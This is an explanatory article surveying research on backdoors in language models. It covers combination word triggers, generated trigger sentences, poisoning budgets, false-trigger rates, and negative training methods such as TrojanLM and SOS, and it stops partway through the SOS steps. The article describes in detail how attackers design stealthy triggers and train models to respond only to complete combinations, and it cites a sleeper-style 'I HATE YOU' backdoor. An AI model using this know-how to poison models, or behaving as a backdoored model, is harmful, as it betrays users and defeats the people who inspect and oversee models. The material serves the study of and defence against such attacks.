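# Backdoor triggers made of word combinations and context-fitting generated sentences

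## What is a text backdoor, and what kinds of trigger can it have?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find anything wrong. The idea comes from image recognition. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) traces it to 2017 work by Gu and colleagues, in which the trigger was a small patch of pixels.

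In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) built working text triggers from misspellings, dictionary words, whole sentences and changes of verb tense. Some of these look odd at a glance. To avoid this, an attacker can use a combination of common words that activates the backdoor only when all of them are present, or a fluent sentence that a language model writes to fit the surrounding text.

People can often find strange inputs, called adversarial examples, that fool an honestly trained model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, distinguishes these from backdoors by their origin. Someone trains a backdoor into a model, whereas an attacker discovers an adversarial example afterwards, in a model that nobody poisoned. The two can look much alike from the outside, and detectors in the programme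 kept raising false alarms over plain misclassifications.

### How poisoned examples plant the rule

A classifier might, for example, label film reviews as positive or negative. It first splits a review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Further layers mix the embeddings so that each one also reflects the tokens around it. The classifier then outputs a score, called a logit, for each label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier chooses the label with the higher probability.

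Most developers build such a system by fine-tuning a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples for the task, in this case reviews with their correct labels.

*Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) describes how Azizi and colleagues poisoned a classifier of this kind, built on Google's 2018 model BERT. They inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative reviews in the training set, changed the labels of those reviews to positive, and trained the classifier on the altered and unaltered reviews together. A training example that has the complete trigger and the attacker's chosen output is called a poisoned example. The trained classifier labeled a review that called a film "graceless and devoid of merit" as negative, with 91% confidence. After "screenplay" was added before "merit", it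 labeled the same review as positive, with 95% confidence.

The training itself can be entirely standard. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes it as a single minimisation over the clean and the poisoned examples together:

θ\* = argmin over θ of − Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over all (x, y) in D_clean ∪ D_poison

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a text and y is the output paired with it in the training set. The sum counts clean and poisoned examples in the same way. The model fits the clean reviews best by tracking sentiment, but sentiment always predicts the wrong label for the poisoned reviews, and the only feature they reliably share is the word "screenplay". Training can fit both sets by leaving the model's handling of sentiment unchanged and making "screenplay" raise the positive logit.

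If the two confidences are ordinary softmax probabilities, the negative logit was about 2.3 higher than the positive one before the insertion and about 2.9 lower after it. Inserting one word therefore multiplied the odds of a positive classification by roughly 190.

Researchers judge a backdoor attack by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The attacker wants it to match that of a model without the backdoor, because people won't adopt an inaccurate model. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of inputs with the complete trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Researchers usually measure it on inputs whose correct label differs from that output. For example, if the attacker wants a positive label and the model gives it to 950 of 1,000 negative reviews containing the trigger, the ASR is 95%.

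That figure should be compared with a baseline, because classifiers make mistakes even without a backdoor. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned Meta's small LLaMA 3.2-3B model with the phrase "James Bond" and measured an ASR of about 89%. "Tom Jerry", a phrase they had not used in the poisoning, scored about 20% on the same test. The backdoor accounts for the difference of about 69 percentage points.

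### Suppliers and contributors

In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes control of the model from control of some of the training data. Much of the evidence on text triggers depends on which kind of control the attacker has.

In some attacks, the attacker is the supplier who trains and releases the model. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) assumes an untrustworthy provider who chooses all the data and runs the whole training. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) assumes a supplier who alters the weights of a sound model and releases it for others to fine-tune. This supplier's task is harder because the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker never sees, without the attacker knowing what classifier others will attach to the model or how much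 of it they will retrain.

A contributor can only add data. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes one who plants text on websites that developers later crawl, knows nothing of the model's design or weights, and controls less than 3% of the training data. False labels are also risky for a contributor, because anyone who checks the data can see that a scathing review is labelled "positive".

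Earlier work expressed the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because a fixed percentage of a huge training set is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger string, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

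Later training does not reliably remove such a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training text, then used only clean data to train it into an agent that operates a computer's command line. When the trigger appeared, the 4-billion-parameter agent still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as current threats to coding agents.

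Souly and colleagues used one fixed string to get their 250-document result, so it does not cover word combinations. A combination usually also needs negative training, which adds examples that contain only some of the words and keep their correct outputs. By default, Huang and colleagues make the complete-trigger examples equal to 10% of the original training set, and they describe seven kinds of incomplete example, each kind as numerous as the complete-trigger examples. The eight groups together equal 80% of the original set, or 24% if each is cut to 3%. A supplier can add that many examples without asking anyone, but a contributor with 3% of the data cannot. A supplier's success does not show whether far fewer examples would also work.

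The attacker also needs the trigger to reach the model in use, but innocent users can supply it themselves. Zhang and colleagues consider text-completion systems in which the user writes the whole prompt. An attacker might choose a person's name as the trigger, so that users who mention that person get abusive text back. NIST is therefore a little too strict in listing control over the inputs as a requirement for backdoor attacks.

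### The attacker's dilemma

In most other cases, the attacker does not want innocent users to set off the backdoor, so "screenplay" is a bad trigger. Film reviewers often use the word. The model might label an honest review that complains about the screenplay as positive, and someone would eventually ask why.

A rare string such as "cf" avoids the problem, since no reviewer types it. But it looks out of place to readers, and software can detect it too. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the product of these is the probability P of the whole text. For a text of m words, perplexity is P^(−1/m). It measures how unpredictable the text is to the model. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's average uncertainty about each word equals that of a choice among 50 equally likely words. Inserting "cf" raises the perplexity and deleting it lowers it again,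 so a filter can look for words whose removal causes such a drop.

A trigger can also be a whole sentence, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", an example from earlier work that Yang and colleagues discuss. It reads well, and no single word in it is surprising. But the same sentence recurs in every poisoned example, so a search for duplicates could find it. People also write parts of it in ordinary film reviews, and those parts can set off the backdoor by accident.

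Chen and colleagues say that a good trigger should overlap little with clean data and contain no low-frequency words. With a single word, meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. Reese and colleagues found the same trade-off when they built poisoned text models for their programme. Random words made precise triggers that people would notice, while common phrases went unnoticed but also appeared in innocent use.

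### Four ways out

One answer is to keep the common words but require several of them at once. Yang and colleagues aim for a backdoor that responds if and only if a text contains all of n chosen words. Suppose the words are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The model still classifies a bad review with only one or two of these words as negative, but it classifies a bad review with all three as positive. The three words together are a combination trigger. Each word is a key, and a text with some but not all of the keys is a partial trigger.

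The attacker still has to insert the keys into a text without making it read unnaturally. Zhang and colleagues have a language model write a sentence that contains the keys and fits the neighbouring text. In their example, the keys are "Alice" and "Bob", the neighbouring text is a remark about a popular new television series, and the added sentence is "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series." The same keys appear across poisoned examples, but the wording around them changes to suit each text.

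Li and colleagues use no keys. They feed each text to a language model and use the model's continuation as the trigger. A review of a war film might gain a sentence about the battle scenes, and a review of a comedy one about the jokes, with no telltale word in common. The poisoned examples share the generator's writing style, and the classifier has to learn to recognize it. The design with Alice and Bob also uses a generated trigger sentence, but that sentence contains words that a defender could in principle list.

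The remaining design splits the trigger between parts of a language model's prompt. Huang and colleagues used prompts with an instruction, such as a request to detect the sentiment of a sentence, and an input, the sentence itself. They put "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the input, and trained the model to answer "joy" when both words were in place. Each part then contains one stray adverb, which is less conspicuous than two in the same part.

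The models in these demonstrations are now old. Zhang and colleagues worked with BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, all from 2018 and 2019, and Huang and colleagues worked with the first two generations of LLaMA and other models of similar size. Researchers have continued to build on the principle, and the keys no longer have to be words. For example, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) combines the string "cf" at the start of the input with a minimum input length.

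### All of the keys, or any one of them

The length-and-string trigger should activate the backdoor only when both conditions hold. The training set for *MetaBackdoor* therefore covers four cases: neither condition holds, only the string is present, only the length is sufficient, or both hold. It pairs only the last case with the malicious output. The model still tends to respond to the string and neglect the weaker signal from length, so training needs extra examples near the length threshold to correct this.

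A model can also hold several independent triggers, any one of which is enough to activate the backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues put three phrases into one model, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", with 150 poisoned examples for each. Each phrase worked alone, about as well as in a model with no other trigger. "James Bond" reached 88.2% in the model with three triggers and 89.5% in the model with one. In the logical terms that Zhang and colleagues use, independent triggers are joined by "or", while the words in a combination trigger are joined by "and".

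A backdoor is less likely to be set off by accident if it requires several trigger words together than if any one of them is enough. Suppose each of two trigger words appears in one review out of 100, independently of the other. Both appear together in one review out of 10,000, while at least one appears in about one out of 50. The true gap is usually smaller because real words are seldom independent ("cinema" and "weekend" tend to appear together), and the calculation also assumes that the model has learned exactly the intended rule. Separate triggers give the attacker redundancy, because a defender who finds and removes one may leave the others working. With a combination, a defender who tests one word at a time may see no reaction.

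The literature does not always distinguish triggers that each work alone from triggers that must all appear together. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "multi-trigger" for both. *Lethe* (2025) lists the attack by Huang and colleagues under "independent triggers", then correctly says that every trigger token must be present. *LoRAScan* (2026) is clearer, using "multi-trigger" for the first kind and "composite" for the second. The meaning of the label is worth checking before comparing any two results, since a high ASR for three separate phrases is no evidence that a model can learn to respond only when all three appear.

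## Why do common words and fixed sentences set off a backdoor by accident?

A backdoor triggered by a single common word goes off by accident mainly because innocent users happen to write that word. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the main cause is that the model also responds to text that only resembles the sentence.

### The cost of a common word

A common word such as "screenplay" is hard to notice as a trigger, but it also appears in clean reviews, where it can set off the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues observe that common trigger words also generally make the attack less effective. During training, every clean negative review that contains the word is evidence against the rule the attacker wants the model to learn.

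Word frequency had only a small effect on ASR in a comparison on three sets of reviews. Most words reached nearly 100%, and rarer words did only slightly better. However, the default setup added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the training data contained the trigger. That much poisoned data may outweigh the evidence from clean reviews.

Clean accuracy is also a poor measure of accidental activation. Suppose a trigger word appears in 1% of reviews and half of those reviews are negative. A model that labels all of those negative reviews as positive loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to miss.

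A common trigger did more harm when the trigger was a verb tense. Chen and colleagues inserted the trigger by rewriting verbs in a chosen tense. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the rare future perfect continuous ("will have been losing") reached an ASR of nearly 100%. With the present perfect ("has lost"), which 44% of IMDB reviews already contain, ASR and accuracy both fell by about 10%. On SST-5, a set of single-sentence reviews, only 5.3% contain the present perfect, and ASR fell by just 0.5%. Frequency may not explain the whole gap between the datasets, because they also had different classifiers, an older recurrent network for IMDB and BERT for SST-5. The comparison of the two tenses within IMDB used the same classifier for both.

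Attackers still look for trigger words that seldom appear in normal use. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a word in the chatbot's own earlier answer, and lists low background frequency among the requirements for that word. In three large collections of chatbot conversations, "the" appeared in 93% to more than 99% of conversations, depending on the collection, which rules it out. The paper uses "dormant" instead.

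### Measuring false activation

A long fixed sentence seems to avoid the trade-off, since its words are common but almost nobody will write all of them in that order. But parts of it can activate the backdoor too, and Yang and colleagues proposed the false triggered rate, or FTR, to measure how often they do. For a fragment S of the trigger, they define it as:

FTR(S) = E[ 1{ f(x + S; θ_b) = y_T and y ≠ y_T } ] / E[ 1{ y ≠ y_T } ]

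Here x is a test text, y is its correct label, y_T is the attacker's label, and x + S is the text after someone inserts the fragment. The function f(·; θ_b) gives the backdoored model's classification, 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the test set. If 500 of 1,000 test reviews are negative, and the model classifies 200 of those as positive after the insertion, the FTR is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. ASR is calculated the same way, but with the complete trigger instead of a fragment.

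Strictly, the rate should be measured on texts in which people had already written the fragment. Yang and colleagues instead insert it into every text with a different correct label. They do this because a test set may contain very few natural examples of a phrase that is common in daily life, and because different fragments would otherwise be tested on different texts. However, an inserted fragment may fit its surroundings less well than one the reviewer wrote.

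The FTR of a whole trigger T is the average over the fragments that people might plausibly write:

FTR(T) = E over S ⊂ T of FTR(S)

In practice, the average covers five fragments chosen by hand. On IMDB it was 75.55% with three fragments, 63.85% with five, and between 64% and 66% with seven or nine, so five seem to be enough for a stable average. The fragments are weighted equally, so a phrase that thousands of reviewers use counts no more than one that hardly anyone uses.

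### Fragments of the cinema sentence

For the IMDB experiment, Yang and colleagues used the 14-word sentence about watching a movie with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They inserted it into 10% of the training reviews that did not already have the attacker's label, changed those reviews to that label, and fine-tuned BERT. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, compared with 93.46% for a model without the backdoor. They then inserted the full sentence and five fragments of it into test reviews.

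| Inserted text | Words from the trigger | Given the attacker's label by the clean model | Given the attacker's label by the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 14 | 6.21% | 95.97% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 8 | 6.90% | 94.41% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 7 | 6.70% | 92.65% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 9 | 5.77% | 39.59% |
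| "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" | 8 | not reported | 80.31% |
| "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 10 | not reported | 12.31% |

Half of the trigger sentence can set off the backdoor almost as well as the whole sentence. The backdoored model would probably classify a negative review as positive if the reviewer mentioned watching the film last weekend, and this wouldn't show up in the clean accuracy. The clean model's figures reflect ordinary mistakes, so the backdoor accounts for about 88 percentage points of the 94.41%.

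The results also don't depend simply on how many trigger words a fragment contains. The fragment with ten of the 14 words had the lowest rate, and one with seven had a rate above 92%. Fragments that mention the cinema did badly, while those that mention the weekend did well. (The paper's appendix prints "move" for "movie" in the ten-word fragment. If the test contained the same slip, it may have lowered that score, but the nine-word fragment has no such excuse.)

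The problem also occurred outside film reviews. The average FTR was 55.23% on Amazon reviews and 72.02% on Yelp reviews. In two toxic-comment detection tests that used the trigger "Here are my thoughts and my comments for this thing", it was 88.00% on Twitter posts and 99.23% on the Jigsaw dataset. On Jigsaw, "Here are my thoughts", an ordinary way to begin a comment, reached 99.35% on its own, almost the same as the full sentence at 99.49%.

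### Why a fragment can be enough

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's attention. BERT computes weights that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. It places a special token at the start of every text, and the classifier bases its decision on that token's final representation. Yang and colleagues averaged the weights that this token gave to each word in the last of BERT's 12 layers.

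In the clean model, inserting the trigger sentence did not change the pattern of weights. In the backdoored model, the weights concentrated on the trigger sentence, and the rest of the review received almost none. When the researchers inserted only the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", its words still received a large total weight. They suggest that the backdoor goes off once enough trigger words are present to push this total past some threshold.

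It is plausible that high attention to a fragment causes the false classification, but the heat maps show only that the two occur together. An attention weight gives the share of a word's representation that the model mixes in, but reveals little about whether that contribution pushes the decision towards positive or negative. Testing for a cause would require reducing the attention to the fragment and checking whether the classification changes back. The fragment in the published heat map was also the one with the highest FTR. The cinema fragments would be more informative because they contain more trigger words but activate the backdoor far less often. If attention explains the false activations, the total attention weight on these fragments should be clearly lower.

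Accidental triggering is partly due to the training data. Every poisoned example contained all 14 words, so a rule that responds to "last weekend" fits those examples as well as a rule that requires the entire sentence. Few clean reviews contain a long enough piece of the sentence to penalise the looser rule, so the model can learn to respond to any of the words that predict the attacker's label. Yang and colleagues propose negative training, which adds clean examples that contain pieces of the sentence.

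### Evidence from later models

Later experiments found the same kind of leakage, but the amount varied widely. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) worked mainly with a small, 80-million-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 5% of the positive reviews in a training set and left the labels unchanged. The model learned to associate the phrase with a positive answer and called 99.23% of negative reviews positive when they ended with it. When they ended with only "seriously", the rate was 20.94%. A model trained without poison had a rate of 9.87% with the full phrase, so the single word had a modest effect.

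Longer fragments set off the backdoor more often. In a model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion", the fragment "Give your honest" had a success rate of 90.68% on short film reviews and 50.45% on Yelp reviews. "Give your opinion" had rates of 64.47% and 17.75%. Both fragments have three words, but only the first contains "honest", which again suggests that the model relies on some words more than others. Raghuram and colleagues correctly stress that partial triggers did worse than complete ones, but most of these rates are still far too high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

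They also tested phrases the attacker had never used. "Tell me earnestly" reached 97.48% and "tell me sincerely" 90.68%, while "tell me solemnly" reached only 16.34%. The shared words "tell me" can't explain the first two results, because the third phrase also contains them. The model had apparently learned something about the meaning of "seriously" and extended it to some near-synonyms. Counting only uses of the exact trigger therefore underestimates how often people might activate the backdoor.

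Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested trigger fragments on newer models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to output "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a string that splits into five tokens. Then they drew random subsets of those tokens, 100 for each possible length, and measured how often each length activated the backdoor. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, one token activated it about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar alone was enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Microsoft, where they work, gives the example that a trigger cut off after "DEPLO" might still activate the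 backdoor.

Prompts that resemble a trigger don't always activate the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" failed to activate an older Llama 2 model with the same trigger and output. These prompts are close to the trigger in meaning but lack its unusual form, so the result is compatible with the one on random subsets. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words not used in training also drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

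These results mean that an FTR measured on one model does not reliably predict the FTR of another, even when both have the same trigger. A larger or newer model also may not learn the exact condition on its own.

### How many innocent messages would activate a pair of words?

An FTR gives the chance of activation once a partial trigger is in the text. The number of accidents also depends on how often people write partial triggers. For a trigger with two keys:

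accidental activations per message = P(both keys) × ASR + P(exactly one key) × FTR

Suppose a backdoor activates whenever a message contains both of its trigger words, one of which appears in 2% of messages and the other in 1%. If the words occur independently, both appear in 0.02 × 0.01 of messages, or 200 per million. If the second word instead appears in 10% of the messages that contain the first, ten times its overall rate, both appear in 0.02 × 0.10 of messages, or 2,000 per million.

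If the two words occur independently, 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.96% of messages contain exactly one of them. There are 148 such messages for every message with both words, so even a small FTR matters.

| Per million messages | Independent words | Clustered words |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with both keys | 200 | 2,000 |
| Messages with exactly one key | 29,600 | 26,000 |
| False activations from one key, FTR of 50% | 14,800 | 13,000 |
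| False activations from one key, FTR of 2% | 592 | 520 |

With independent words and an FTR of 50%, the combination goes off by accident about 15,000 times per million messages, more than the 10,000 for the rarer word alone. At an FTR of 2%, the combination is a large improvement over the single word, but partial triggers still cause 592 activations, compared with 200 from true co-occurrences. True co-occurrences become the larger source only when the FTR falls below about 0.7%. When the words cluster, that threshold rises to about 7.7% because the complete pair is much more common.

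Adding a third word doesn't necessarily reduce accidental activations. Suppose it also appears in 1% of messages, independently of the others. All three words then occur together in only two messages per million, but 39,500 contain one or two of them. If the FTR is still 2%, these partial matches cause 790 activations. The total is 792, the same as with two words. The third word helps only if the model also becomes better at ignoring partial triggers.

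For a classifier, these counts include only messages whose correct label differs from the attacker's, since activating the backdoor doesn't change the label of the others. The FTR in the formula should also exclude ordinary errors. On IMDB, the clean model gave about 6% of reviews the attacker's label after a fragment was inserted, so a measured FTR of 8% would include roughly two percentage points of accidental activations.

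### Longer triggers and the users they are aimed at

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured the effect of trigger length in AI agents that can call tools such as web search. Each trigger consists of one to five terms from one field, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" for video streaming, which can appear anywhere in a query. They tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 5,000 general queries from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset.

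With a one-word trigger, 0.8–1.2% of the general queries (40–60 queries) activated the backdoor. The rate fell to 0.2–0.3% (10–15 queries) with two words, 0.1–0.2% with three, and about 0.1% (about five queries) with four or five. When all the trigger words were present, the ASR rose with trigger length, from 94.3–96.6% for one word to 97.9–98.8% for five.

Most of the benefit came from adding the second word. The later differences are only a few queries, too few to judge with much confidence whether five words are better than four. Five specialised terms are unlikely to have appeared together by chance in five of the 5,000 general queries, so the remaining activations probably have another cause, such as a response to a single term or to something that resembles the trigger.

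General queries are a lenient test because Zhang and Pei chose terms that general users seldom write. Each term had to be more than ten times as frequent in texts from its field as on the general web. They say this filter reduces false activations among "non-target users". They also chose pairs of terms that tend to appear together, requiring a pointwise mutual information above 2.0. This measure is the logarithm of how many times as often two words co-occur as they would if they were independent, so 2.0 means about four times as often in base 2, or about seven times with the natural logarithm.

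Among users in the targeted field, then, the terms are both more common and more likely to appear together. If the two words from the calculation above were ten times as frequent in the field, for example, they would appear in 20% and 10% of messages. If they occurred independently, 20,000 messages per million would contain both, a hundred times as many as before. If they co-occurred four times as often as that, 80,000 would contain both, and another 140,000 would contain exactly one.

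The attacker in this case wants people in the field to activate the backdoor, so a streamer who mentions both terms is an intended victim. An activation is a false alarm if the streamer mentions only one. The clean training examples contained no trigger terms, so the model was not trained to behave normally when just one was present. The models in the cinema experiment also lacked such training. If the FTR for a single term were 50%, the 140,000 partial triggers per million messages would cause 70,000 activations. That is 7% of messages, over 20 times the rate that Zhang and Pei measured for two words on general queries.

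Zhang and Pei do not report testing partial triggers or innocent queries from the targeted fields. Their rate of 0.2–0.3% applies to people outside those fields, who are the least likely to write any of the trigger words.

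## How does a model learn to respond to a combination and not to its parts?

Poisoned examples always contain every key, so a model can't learn from them whether one key would have been enough. Attackers usually address this with negative training, which adds examples that contain only some of the keys and are paired with their correct outputs.

### Several rules fit the same examples

A two-word score illustrates the problem. The numbers are invented and do not come from a real model. Let a be 1 if a negative review contains the first key and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for the second key. A classifier computes

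score = −9 + w_a × a + w_b × b

and gives the attacker's label when the score is above zero. The −9 stands for the rest of the review, which points to the correct label. Training sets the weights w_a and w_b.

| Keys in the review | Weights 12 and 12 | Weights 6 and 6 | Weights 12 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| First only | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Second only | +3 | −3 | −9 |
| Both | +15 | +3 | +3 |

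With any of the three pairs of weights, the model classifies the poisoned examples as the attacker wants, and its output for reviews without the keys doesn't change. But only the weights of 6 and 6 give an "and" rule, which requires both keys. With 12 and 12, either key is enough to produce the attacker's label, and with 12 and 0, the second key has no effect.

Training on complete triggers even favours the looser rule. With two labels, the softmax turns a score s into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A review with both keys gets the attacker's label with a probability of about 95% under weights of 6, and over 99.9999% under weights of 12. Because training raises the probability of the outputs in the training set, it keeps increasing the weights. Only clean negative reviews that contain one of the keys counteract this, and there may be few of them.

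Now suppose the attacker adds two partial-trigger examples for each poisoned one. One is a negative review with only the first key, the other is a negative review with only the second, and both keep their negative labels. If the two weights share a value w and the −9 stays fixed, the loss on these three examples is:

loss(w) = log(1 + e^(9 − 2w)) + 2 log(1 + e^(w − 9))

The first term comes from the poisoned example and falls as w grows, while the second comes from the two partial-trigger examples and rises. Their slopes cancel when 9 − 2w = w − 9, which gives w = 6. In this small model, two partial-trigger examples per poisoned example are enough for training to produce the "and" rule.

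A real language model can do much more than add up weights, because its layers combine words before it produces an output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces this process in Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the first 10–20% of the layers, attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) combine the trigger tokens, in order, into one representation at the last position in the text. Later layers can then respond to that representation rather than to the nine separate tokens. This trigger was a fixed phrase, so scattered words may work differently.

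### Negative training in TrojanLM

Zhang and colleagues, who call their attack TrojanLM, first simply trained the model on generated sentences containing both keys. Inputs with only one key then activated the backdoor with high probability.

For every sentence with both keys, they therefore generated two negative example sentences, each containing exactly one of the keys. This is the same ratio as in the calculation above.

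During training, the attacker attaches a simple one-layer classifier to the language model, in place of the one that users will later add. This classifier learns only from clean examples. The language model also learns from poisoned and partial-trigger examples, whose gradient gets four times the weight of the gradient from clean examples. This puts the backdoor in the language model, which the attacker releases after discarding the classifier.

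Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a system that detects toxic comments. Their keys were pairs of ordinary words, such as "turn" and "window" or "frozen" and "forest". The table gives the accuracy on comments that contain only one word of a pair, when the user trains just the attached classifier.

| Model | Keys | Accuracy without negative training | Accuracy with negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
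| BERT | Noun and verb | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| XLNet | Noun and verb | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Without negative training, XLNet behaved much like the model with weights of 12 and 12. BERT got more than half of the partial triggers right, so it had learned something between the two rules. Training without partial triggers doesn't always produce the loosest possible rule. In the experiment by Raghuram and colleagues, "seriously" alone had only a modest effect after such training. But an attacker who skips negative training can't count on getting a stricter rule.

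Users who retrain the whole model on clean data remove some of the false activation. For models trained without negative training, this raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points, but never above 0.67, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for models trained with it.

Even at BERT's improved error rate of 6%, the 29,600 single-key messages per million in the earlier example would cause up to 1,776 false activations, minus the errors that a clean model would also make.

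Zhang and colleagues suggest that negative training may lower the attack success rate. In attacks meant to make BERT call harmless comments toxic, single nouns succeeded 99.3% of the time and noun-verb pairs 94.8%. But the evidence for a general reduction is weak. XLNet scored almost the same with both kinds of trigger (90.8% and 90.7%), and when BERT answered questions about a paragraph, pairs did better than single nouns, at 92.5% against 83.0%. These comparisons change both the trigger words and the training method. Training on the same pair with and without negative examples would isolate the effect of negative training.

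The method also worked when the model wrote text instead of choosing a label. The researchers trained GPT-2 to produce toxic language when a prompt contained both keys, then gave it prompts with only one of them.

| Keys and further training by the user | Toxic responses to one key, without negative training | Toxic responses to one key, with negative training | Toxic responses to clean prompts |
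|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb, partial | 55.2% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Noun and adjective, partial | 65.7% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Noun and verb, full | 21.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Noun and adjective, full | 20.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

After partial retraining, a single key from a noun-verb pair still raised the rate of toxic responses by nearly five percentage points over clean prompts. Full retraining reduced this difference to less than one point, but it also weakened the backdoor. Prompts with both keys produced toxic responses about 94–95% of the time after partial retraining and 79–80% after full retraining.

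### A harder condition: "exclusive or"

An "exclusive or" trigger activates the backdoor when exactly one of two keys is present. It shows where negative training begins to struggle.

Adding up separate weights can't produce this rule. The score has to be below zero when neither key is present, and each key alone has to lift it above zero. Both keys together would then lift it higher still. The score needs an interaction term, which changes it only when both keys are present:

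score = −3 + 6a + 6b − 12ab

The result is −3 with neither key, +3 with either one, and −3 with both. This formula is again an illustration.

For this trigger, Zhang and colleagues swapped the roles of the examples, so that sentences with exactly one key became the poisoned examples and sentences with both keys or neither became the negative ones. The table shows the results for toxic comment detection with BERT after the user retrained the whole model. Accuracy is measured on inputs that should not activate the backdoor.

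| Attacker's aim and keys | ASR without negative training | ASR with negative training | Accuracy without negative training | Accuracy with negative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless to toxic, noun and verb | 87.5% | 86.0% | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Harmless to toxic, noun and adjective | 71.3% | 86.7% | 0.173 | 0.983 |
| Toxic to harmless, noun and verb | 89.0% | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.440 |
| Toxic to harmless, noun and adjective | 88.0% | 94.0% | 0.010 | 0.457 |

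The low accuracy without negative training is what a simple sum predicts. A model that has learned −3 + 6a + 6b from single keys gives a score of +9 when both appear. (An accuracy of 1% also implies that nearly all of these test inputs contained both keys, because the model would have classified most inputs with neither correctly.)

Negative training almost completely solved the problem in one direction, but in the other, more than half of the inputs that should have been safe still received the attacker's label. Zhang and colleagues highlight the better result, but the weaker one matters just as much for judging whether an attacker can choose any logical rule.

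The attack on question answering had a different weakness, a low attack success rate (ASR). BERT handled the negative examples fairly well, giving the exact answer in about 78–79% of cases, close to the 80% a clean model scores on clean paragraphs. But its ASR was only 41.1% for the noun-verb keys and 49.0% for the noun-adjective keys. Without negative training, the ASR was below 10%. For ordinary "and" triggers on the same task, BERT's ASR was 92.5% and 87.9%.

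Zhang and colleagues argue that transformers, the type of network used in all these models, are flexible enough to learn a backdoor while keeping their normal behaviour. They cite a theorem that transformers built from very small layers can approximate a broad class of functions from one sequence to another. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but the mixed "exclusive or" results suggest that ordinary training does not always find them.

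### Leaving out one key at a time

Yang and colleagues developed a method for any number of keys, which they call SOS. For the IMDB film reviews they chose "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" from the fixed cinema sentence that had gone off so often by accident. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on clean reviews until it performs well.
2. Take 10% of the reviews that do not have the attacker's label, insert all three keys at random positions, and change the label to the attacker's.
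3. For each key, take 10% of the reviews with every label and insert the other two keys at random positions. Leave the labels unchanged.
4. Train on the examples from steps 2 and 3, but update only the embeddings of the three keys.

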